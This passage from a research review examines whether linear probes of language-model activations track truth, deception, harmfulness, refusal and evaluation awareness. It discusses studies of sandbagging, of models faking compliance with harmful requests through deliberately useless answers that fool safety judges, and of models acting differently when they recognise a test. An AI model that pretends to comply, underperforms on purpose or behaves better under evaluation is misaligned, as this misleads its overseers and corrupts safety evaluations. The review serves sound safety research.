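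The reversal makes sense if the probe had learned something like whether the words in a sentence belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together in both versions, but adding "doesn't" makes the sentence false. Like the rival in Jayabahu's game, negation reverses truth without changing the correlated property.

Burns and colleagues' method, CCS, did no better. Its accuracy on simple statements and their negations was 50–57%, where 50% is the lowest possible because researchers may choose which side to call true. At the last layer, the probe had merely learned to detect negation. Its average output was 0.97 for sentences without negation and 0.04 for sentences with it. These outputs are confident and add up to about 1, which is all that CCS requires. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many properties would meet these requirements equally well. For example, the probability that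 a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not must also add up to 1.

Some researchers think labelled data can't fully settle whether a probe measures truth. People can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to check and present in textbooks. Better datasets can separate truth from some of these properties, but removing all of them would leave statements that nobody could label with confidence.

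Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare using such a probe to forecasting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and he doesn't invest according to them. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern of activations counts as a belief only if it carries information about the truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

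### Two replies about the geometry of truth

Marks and Tegmark accepted that a probe might learn a property correlated with truth instead of truth itself, and they designed datasets to rule out some of these properties, including how likely the text is. For statements placing cities in countries, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. They also trained probes on likely and unlikely text with no factual content. These probes scored below chance on datasets where truth and probability conflicted, so likelihood alone can't explain the better results of the truth probes.

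Training on statements and their opposites generally helped probes transfer to new data. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. Those two tasks seem to share little apart from truth or something close to it.

The steering evidence is less specific, because steering with a "truth direction" can succeed even if the direction represents something else. A direction learned from statements about cities and their negations moved LLaMA-2-13B's output for false statements 85% of the way to its output for true ones, and a direction learned from the text with no factual content moved it 70% of the way. The second direction may have worked because likelihood and truth were almost perfectly correlated in the test statements. Marks and Tegmark also concede much of Levinstein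 and Herrmann's objection. They say their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to distinguish truth from being commonly believed or verifiable.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negation more precisely. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

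Among affirmative statements, the average difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe learns the sum of the two directions. Among negated statements, the difference is 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's separation of true from false negated statements is then proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did. If the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98, and the researchers found a similar pair of directions in other models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

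Their classifier, trained only on simple statements, also correctly classified about 94% of 104 role-played replies, such as an estate agent's false denial that a house has termites. Logistic regression averaged 79%. This is good evidence that some truth directions generalise beyond their training data. But the paper shows only that truth has at least two dimensions in these models, and another kind of statement might reveal a third property that correlated with truth in the statements tested so far.

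### Compliance in published lie detectors

Instruction-following turned out to be one such property. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested eight published probes, one of them in two versions. In the test for compliance, the prompt asks a question such as "What is 7+6?" and requires the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama-3.3-70B, eight of the nine probes scored below chance, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests, so its success here doesn't suggest that it measured truth.

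The researchers also had models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. This doesn't settle whether a model in character is lying. At first, the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could succeed by detecting the system prompt. They then placed both answers after the same character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for four of the published probes and for a new one.

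| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after a reply (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
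| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes failed when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that compliance contributed, since a true answer violates the instruction to play the character. But the next two probes still performed well with the same prompt, despite doing even worse on the compliance test. Conversely, on Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones but only 0.171 on the characters. Obedience to a formatting rule is evidently not the whole explanation, and the researchers expect to find other confounding properties.

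The new probe uses much the same remedy as Jayabahu's. Its training data include true and false statements, negated statements, and yes/no questions that the model is instructed in the system prompt to answer incorrectly, so its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on role-played characters is more impressive, because its training data include none.

### Two other results below chance

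Jayabahu discusses two published results that might suggest a model has hidden the truth. The first is from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026). According to Jayabahu, deception probes in that study had a mean AUROC of 0.376 outside their original domain, across four models, after reward training that never penalised the models for being detected. The standard deviation was 0.261, which is too large for all the averaged values to have been below chance (0.5), so the mean doesn't describe a consistent reversal.

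In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to train probes on Gemma-2-9B, then tested them on ten datasets. They reported an AUROC of 0.374 on one dataset, in which the model is under pressure to contradict a fact it knows. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same data. Across the ten datasets, the standard instructions averaged 0.689, and a single pair of instructions chosen on separate validation data averaged 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked those pairs using the test results.

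Natarajan and colleagues also trained about 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the layer for only 2.7%. The 0.374 therefore reflects the instructions used to train the probe at least as much as it reflects the model. When the researchers trained probes on part of each test dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such probes can exploit quirks of a dataset, but their success is evidence that the activations contained some useful information.

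*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a smaller gap of the same kind. A probe trained on other data had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on the sandbagging data, using only 100 directions in the activations, reached 0.869. The first probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer, although the activations contained information that could be used to detect sandbagging.

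Probes trained on instruction pairs have their own version of aliasing, because their labels match whether the model lied only as far as the model obeys. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree in a share

γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of the rounds in which the deceptive instruction asks for a lie, where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of such rounds under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both every time, so γ was 1 and its answers could not show which label a probe had learned. In another test, Jayabahu inserted replies that gave no answer at all, so none could be a lie. Probes still told the two instructions apart, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new rounds and wordings.

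None of this proves that aliasing caused either of the below-chance results. Jayabahu didn't reproduce them and claims only that a low AUROC isn't enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

### Checks on a reported disagreement

The most useful check is to test a truth probe where truth conflicts with the other properties it is most likely to track. This means using true statements that are negated, improbable or contrary to an instruction, with true and false answers following the same prompt. The test also needs enough of these cases. If truth and another property agree in 95% of cases, finding 25 conflicting cases takes about 500 in total, and at 99% agreement it takes about 2,500. If the two always agree, more data won't show which one the probe tracks.

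When a probe scores below chance, researchers should train a second one on labelled examples from the new setting before concluding that the information has gone. If the second probe succeeds, it still has to beat a classifier that uses only the text. When comparing prompts or stages of training, researchers should report results from a frozen probe alongside those from the refitted ones.

Honest and deceptive examples should also come from the same model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors of sandbagging that read numerical summaries of a model's text instead of its activations. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive text when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive text came from the same model. They had learned to recognise the model, and could also tell one model's honest text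 from another's. An activation probe that compares a model fine-tuned to lie with its honest original could likewise detect which model it is reading instead of whether the model is lying, so Lin and colleagues recommend including comparisons in which both models are honest.

Researchers also need to check whether a model's answers depend on the truth, as well as whether the model believes them. Jayabahu recommends reporting the rate of false answers separately for each correct answer. A model that lies in half of its rounds and one that always answers "1" can have the same overall rate, but only the first model's answers depend on the truth.

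## Do harmfulness readings match what models refuse?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. When this training works, the model refuses exactly the harmful requests, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests could be detecting either the harm or the coming refusal. A truth probe has the same problem when the model is always asked for the true answer. We can tell harm and refusal apart only when the model makes a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

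When a model answers a request that a probe marks as harmful, the model may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Alternatively, the probe may be reacting to words and phrasings that are common in harmful requests, in which case the disagreement is evidence about the probe's training data and not about the model.

### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests for each layer and template token. Template tokens are the markers between the user's message and the model's reply. For each model, they kept the one direction that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while changing little else.

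Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse far fewer harmful ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B would not list the health benefits of yoga, because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

That reply could mean that the direction represents harm, and that adding it made the model judge yoga dangerous. Or the direction may only start a refusal, after which the model writes the kind of excuse that usually follows one. Arditi and colleagues' method for finding the direction doesn't settle this, because they labelled the prompts by harm but chose among candidate directions by their effect on refusal.

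The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also qualifies the idea of a single refusal direction. It computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, although those for safety-related refusals resembled one another. Steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal without being the only way models represent it.

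### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the mistakes of three chat models to separate harmfulness from refusal. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token, just before the reply begins. Both positions can carry information from the whole request.

At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model had refused and for harmless ones that it had accepted. They then gave the activation h of any other request the score

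s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless),

where each μ is one of the two averages. A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful group. The next table shows where the models' mistakes mostly fell.

| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | With the refused harmful requests | With the accepted harmless requests |
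| Harmless, but refused | With the accepted harmless requests | With the refused harmful requests |

The middle column groups requests by harm and the last column groups them by refusal. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. It is unsurprising at the last template token, because the model is about to write the first word of its reply, and "Sorry" and "Sure" require different activations. The grouping by harm at the earlier token is more informative.

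Zhao and colleagues then computed two directions from average activations. The harmfulness direction runs from the average for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. The refusal direction runs from the average for accepted requests to the average for refused ones, at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1, although some of the difference between them could come from using different token positions.

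Steering is a better test, but ordinary steering cannot separate the two directions, because a model that represents a request as harmful will also refuse it. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added, and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. The researchers therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

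For harmless requests, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results with other wordings and in the other models.

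This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. Refusals also often start with "No", so the refusal direction might make a request seem more harmful and still produce "No", because its push towards that word outweighs the change in judgement. Answer words unrelated to refusal would give a clearer result.

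### How often the reading contradicts the model

The researchers also turned the score into a detector, Latent Guard. It averages s over all layers at the last token of the request and classifies the request as harmful if the average is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. The table covers only requests that the chat model got wrong, so each Latent Guard figure is also the share of those requests on which the internal reading contradicts the model's behaviour.

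| Request | Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but refused | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Harmless, but refused | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmful, but answered | Latent Guard | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmful, but answered | Llama Guard 3 | 45.5% | 37.3% | 59.4% |

The disagreement is large for harmless requests. These come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, so a detector that reacted only to those words should have done badly. For harmful requests, the result depends on the model. Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered many harmful requests for which the internal reading was also "harmless", so the reading and the behaviour agree in those cases. The models may have failed to recognise the harm.

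A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while its harmfulness reading persists. Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on three kinds of prompt that the models had failed to refuse. For two kinds, it flagged at least 91% of the prompts in five of six comparisons and 53.5% in the sixth. For the third kind, it flagged only 41.6–75.0%, so those prompts seem to have changed the reading as well as the refusal. When the researchers instead weakened refusal through further training, the average reading for harmful requests barely changed.

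These figures are weakened by how the researchers defined refusal. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A reply that avoided the harmful part of a request without using such a phrase would count as an answer, so the harmfulness reading would seem to contradict the model's behaviour even though the reply was safe.

### Results from newer models

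Several studies from 2026 support the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) compares the two directions at every layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and reports the same general structure in five model families. The similarity between the directions changes with depth, and in Llama they diverge most in the late layers. How distinct the two properties look can therefore depend on the layer at which cosine similarity is measured.

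In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe detects harmful intent at middle layers, before the model has settled on its response. In two examples, the probe at layer 16 strongly indicated harm, but changing one later step of the computation changed whether the model refused. A strong harm reading was therefore not enough to produce a refusal.

Refusal still depends partly on harm. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, copied parts of OLMo-3's activations on one request into its activations on a matched request. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying a wider set of moral directions, whereas the effect on the model's moral judgements grew as more directions were copied. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral directions.

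Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction lowered its refusal rate from 25% to 0%, while its score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). These results suggest that harm is one input to refusal, and that a model can stop refusing while keeping its moral judgement. However, the copying test used only 42 pairs, and the result was different for Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal depended on broader moral content. Refusal also depends on other inputs, such as signs that a prompt is a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) links these signs to refusal through shared neurons in QwQ-32B.

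A similar gap between detection and refusal exists when the reason to refuse is ignorance instead of harm. Gemma 2 2B, for example, could detect invented entities but usually made up answers about them. Galeone and colleagues found nearly the same angle between detection and refusal in three other models, but the models behaved very differently. Llama 3.2 1B always refused, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 40% of the questions, and Gemma 2 9B mostly made up answers, as Gemma 2 2B did.

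In Gemma 2 2B, the direction that produced refusals detected invented entities poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.7. Galeone and colleagues conclude that recognising an invented entity and refusing to discuss it are separate computations. But some signal must connect them in Llama, since it refused questions about invented entities and answered those about real ones.

Wording could explain part of the detection here too. The length of a name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly, so a name like "Norlandia" evidently looks unusual from the start. A reading from one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, so it may track how familiar an entity is rather than whether it exists. If so, a model should not always refuse when the reading is high, because a question about an obscure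 country still has a right answer.

### Replies that only look harmful

The record of whether a model refused can also be wrong. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied replies that appear to comply with a harmful request but are deliberately useless. In one example, QwQ-32B gave instructions involving chemicals that do not exist. A judge that reads only the reply may record that the model complied, even though it withheld what the user wanted.

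The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many models often chose to pretend, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The tendency varied even within model families and had no clear relation to general capability. Offering the option in the prompt may have encouraged models to pretend, so these rates do not measure how often models fake compliance in ordinary use.

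Next, they instructed the models to write fake harmful replies and gave the replies to eight automatic judges. The fakes misled all eight judges, including two designed to distinguish useful answers from useless ones. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its general tendency to miss harmful content.

To test whether activations reveal the pretence, Panfilov and colleagues trained probes on instructed honesty and dishonesty, using the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They needed answers they could verify, so they used school maths problems rewritten with harmful themes. They first found problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then told the model to answer harmful questions deceptively. They counted a wrong answer as dishonest if the model could otherwise solve the problem.

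The table compares the probe at its best layer with GPT-5, which read the model's written reasoning and answer. F1 combines the share of dishonest answers caught with the share of flagged answers that were dishonest. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Probe F1 | GPT-5 F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
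| Nemotron-7B | 26.9 | 16.7 |
| Nemotron-14B | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |

The probe works well only on the larger models, and on those GPT-5 does about as well without access to activations. Panfilov and colleagues think GPT-5 succeeds because the models often state their plan to deceive in their reasoning. The probe's score averages over the reasoning tokens, so the probe could be detecting the same statements. Both methods fail on the smallest models, which might mean that many of the wrong answers were mistakes, not lies.

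On harmful requests without verifiable answers, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake replies from the three 32-billion-parameter models and at most 4.8% of replies to harmless requests. Honesty alone may not explain this gap, because the two groups also differ in topic and in whether the model was instructed to deceive. The instruction is a particular concern because probes trained this way can detect the instruction itself, and they gave unreliable results when models falsely denied knowledge to users with harmful intentions.

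Two tests partly answer the concern. The researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems without any instruction, and the probe still separated its wrong answers from its honest ones. Steering along the probe's direction changed the share of wrong answers to the harmful maths problems to anywhere between 5% and 96%. But when Panfilov and colleagues tested models whose written reasoning did not reflect what they were doing, the probes gave no useful signal. The method therefore corrects some false reports of compliance in large models that reason openly, but we can't assume it works elsewhere.

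### Does the probe follow the wording?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against harmfulness probes. They trained probes on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, using public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so the task required little understanding of harm.

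The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. They caught between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. A badly placed threshold could explain some of these misses, but not all. In five of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged the harmless prompts in Dolly, another new dataset, more often than the harmful prompts in either HarmBench or AdvBench.

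Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something innocent and keep the rest of the wording, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they classified 82.7–100% as harmless.

The first result is direct evidence that the probes followed sentence structure. The second is less decisive, because the same probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless whether they were or not. Rephrasing harmful prompts in the same way would show whether the probes still detected them. The probes also misclassified 40–80% of safe XSTest prompts as harmful.

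These experiments show only what the probes learned, and the activations may contain more. The training data included no harmless prompts written like the harmful ones, so training did not penalise the probes for relying on sentence structure. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless datasets. The transferred probes missed most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, so the models' answers were more accurate than the probes there. But the reported results of this direct test do not include the rewritten prompts, which would have shown whether the models also relied on phrasing.

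*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The probes seem to detect something beyond individual words, but an alarming tone can still cause false positives.

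Latent Guard seemed to avoid this problem in Zhao and colleagues' results, but they tested it mainly on the model's mistakes. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a detector catches 60 of the remaining 100. The detector does better than the model on those 100, but if it misses 15% of the other 900, it catches only 825 in total, fewer than the model refuses on its own.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading harm from activations in 15 models. It confirms that harmfulness and refusal can be read at separate positions. But when each detector was allowed no more false alarms than the model's own refusals produced, the reading at the end of the request caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did. Latent Guard also did worse than a classifier based on word counts. Trained probes only matched a classifier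 based on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The detectors that compared best with refusal were those most closely tied to the model's decision to refuse, and these are the least able to reveal harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

The harm in a request is usually visible in its text, unlike a lie, which depends on what the speaker believes. A good text classifier may therefore detect harm as well as the model does, so a probe that fails to beat one doesn't prove that the model can't recognise harm. The probe's failure does mean that the activations add little for a monitor, and that a high probe reading on one request is weak evidence of what the model recognised.

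There is therefore good evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing, mainly from the steering experiments and from the way models' mistakes group at the two token positions. When a probe and a model's behaviour disagree on a particular request, it is often just as plausible that the probe is responding to wording, and this is usually the better explanation for probes trained on standard harmful and harmless datasets. A more convincing test would use pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, only one of them harmful, and would include both harmful and harmless requests that the model answers and that it refuses. Asking the model separately whether each request is harmful would show how often it recognises the harm and complies anyway, and whether the probe predicts those cases better than the wording of the request does.

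## Do models say so when they internally register a test?

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on how much the prompt looks like a test, as well as on how harmful the request is. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety evaluations will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Developers therefore track evaluation awareness, usually by having a second model search the first model's reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." That search misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Probes of the model's activations might find those cases.

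Such disagreements are harder to verify than disagreements about facts. A researcher can look up the capital of Connecticut, but not whether a model recognised a prompt as a test. Most studies therefore label prompts by their source, so a benchmark question counts as a test and a real user's question doesn't. But a benchmark question may look ordinary to the model, and real users sometimes try to trick models.

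### Asking the model and probing it

The simplest approach is to ask the models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as evaluation or ordinary use. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes these results and adds newer ones for 12 models, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89.

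Some of this ability may come from recognising a writing style. Li and colleagues had six models rate how test-like transcripts of ordinary use seemed, and the same six models had written the transcripts. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have explained none because no transcript came from a test.

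Asking a model also can't show whether it recognised a test during the task, because the question itself introduces the idea. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, avoided this by probing Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from questions such as whether the model was aware it was being evaluated. They filled in "yes" or "no" as the model's answer and took the difference between the average activations for the two. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), drawn from either testing or ordinary use, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The probe's score is slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best of 80 layers.

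The probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in four datasets used to study deception as tests. Models in many deception studies may therefore recognise the set-up. However, the probe also gave test-like readings for maths questions from real users, so it may partly be detecting exam-style questions. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare the probe's readings with what Llama wrote about being tested, so their study doesn't show whether the two disagree.

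Their steering results give little reason to think that Llama used the probed direction. When they told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so it is doubtful that the better features are relevant.

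### Six models that rarely mention a test

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made the missing comparison in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probe is a direction in the model's activations, calculated as the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the last token. A high score indicates ordinary use and a low score indicates a test.

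The researchers checked the probe on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. In every model, at least one layer separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.7. At several other layers the AUROC was below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. Nemotron's last-token activations separated the sources only in the earliest layers. When the researchers averaged its activations over all tokens, the probe ranked the two sources backwards in the middle layers, with an AUROC of about 0.3.

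The 16 pairs match in style and topic, but the WildChat and MASK prompts differ in both. A direction that responds to the word "evaluator" may also respond to the role-play and formal instructions in MASK. Random directions scored close to 0.5, so not just any direction separates the two sources, but this one could still be responding to style.

Heidari and colleagues then collected three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored what each model wrote from 0 to 3. A score of 0 meant no sign of evaluation awareness, 1 a weak or ambiguous hint, 2 an explicit statement, and 3 a decision to change the answer because of the test. The first two columns of figures below give their results, and the last gives the highest correlation a perfect probe could reach, which follows from the first column.

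| Model | Score above 0 | Score of 2 or 3 | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.17% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.10% | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.20% | 0.31 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.13% | 0.41 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.10% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07 |

The judge gave a score of 0 to at least 93.9% of each model's replies, although all the prompts came from a benchmark. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's stayed below 0.19 in absolute value. Heidari and colleagues conclude that what the models represent and what they say are only weakly connected.

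### How weak is a correlation of 0.19?

The correlation would be low even for a perfect probe, because so few replies mention a test. Suppose that a share p of replies score above 0, all with the same score, and that the probe ranks every one of them above the rest. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, the flagged replies have an average rank of 1 − p/2 and the others (1 − p)/2, a difference of ½ however small p is. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of the judge's scores, √(p(1 − p)), and dividing by that of the ranks, 1/√12, gives

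ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p)).

The limit is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B and 0.07 for Nemotron. It is slightly too high for a probe that reads only the prompt, because such a probe gives all three replies the same score. The study's other measure, mutual information (how much knowing one score reduces uncertainty about the other), is limited in a similar way. The measured values stayed below 0.04 nats, but at Nemotron's rate of hints even a perfect probe could reach only about 0.01 nats.

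For an imperfect probe, the same calculation gives ρ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × ρ_max, where the AUROC measures how well the probe picks out the replies that contain a hint. The highest correlation, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, and the correlation of 0.159 for Olmo3-7B corresponds to 0.76. Both are above the 0.7 that the researchers treat as evidence of an internal representation. However, they report absolute correlations, so the probe may have tended to score replies with a hint lower than those without one.

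The comparison with random directions is stronger evidence that the probe doesn't predict what the models say. Random directions reached correlations of 0.134 for Qwen3-32B and 0.124 for Olmo3-7B, equivalent to AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.70. Random directions did better than the probe in the other four models. The baseline is demanding because it takes the highest value from ten random directions per layer, while the probe had only one. But a direction that captured what led the models to mention a test should have beaten it easily.

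All the prompts in the comparison came from MASK, which made this harder. If a model registers nearly all of them as tests, the probe has little variation to predict. The hints are also poor evidence of recognition. Nearly all the scores above 0 were 1s, and some were for remarks made within a role, such as a spokesman's thought that a reporter was "testing my confidence". A model can make such a remark without recognising that it is in a benchmark.

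A second judge, which scored from 0 to 100, found signs of evaluation awareness in 57–67% of replies from the post-trained Olmo models, compared with 3–6% for the first judge. The probe's correlation with the new scores was still at most 0.17. A shortage of positive scores can't explain this, because with 60% of replies above 0 the correlation could reach about 0.85. But the second judge mostly reacted to reasoning about the assigned role. The researchers read 80 replies that it had scored at 75 or more and the first judge had scored at 0, and only four mentioned an evaluation. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence about recognition of tests, and the disagreement between the judges is larger than most of the effects that the study measures.

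### Steering the models towards the evaluator

Steering along the probe's direction changed what the models wrote, even though the probe barely predicted it. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the judge's average score rose by up to 0.2 points for Olmo3-32B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.03 without steering, so at its most responsive layer the typical reply went from no mention of a test to something between a hint and an explicit statement. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly to steering and often returned nothing.

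These gains are the largest found across many layers and strengths, and they are measured against unsteered replies, not replies steered in random directions. The direction also came from prompts that named an evaluator, so adding it may have much the same effect as telling the model that an evaluator is present. The model could then write about evaluators whether or not it had recognised MASK as a benchmark. The result shows that the direction can affect what models say about tests, but not that the models had already recognised the test without saying so.

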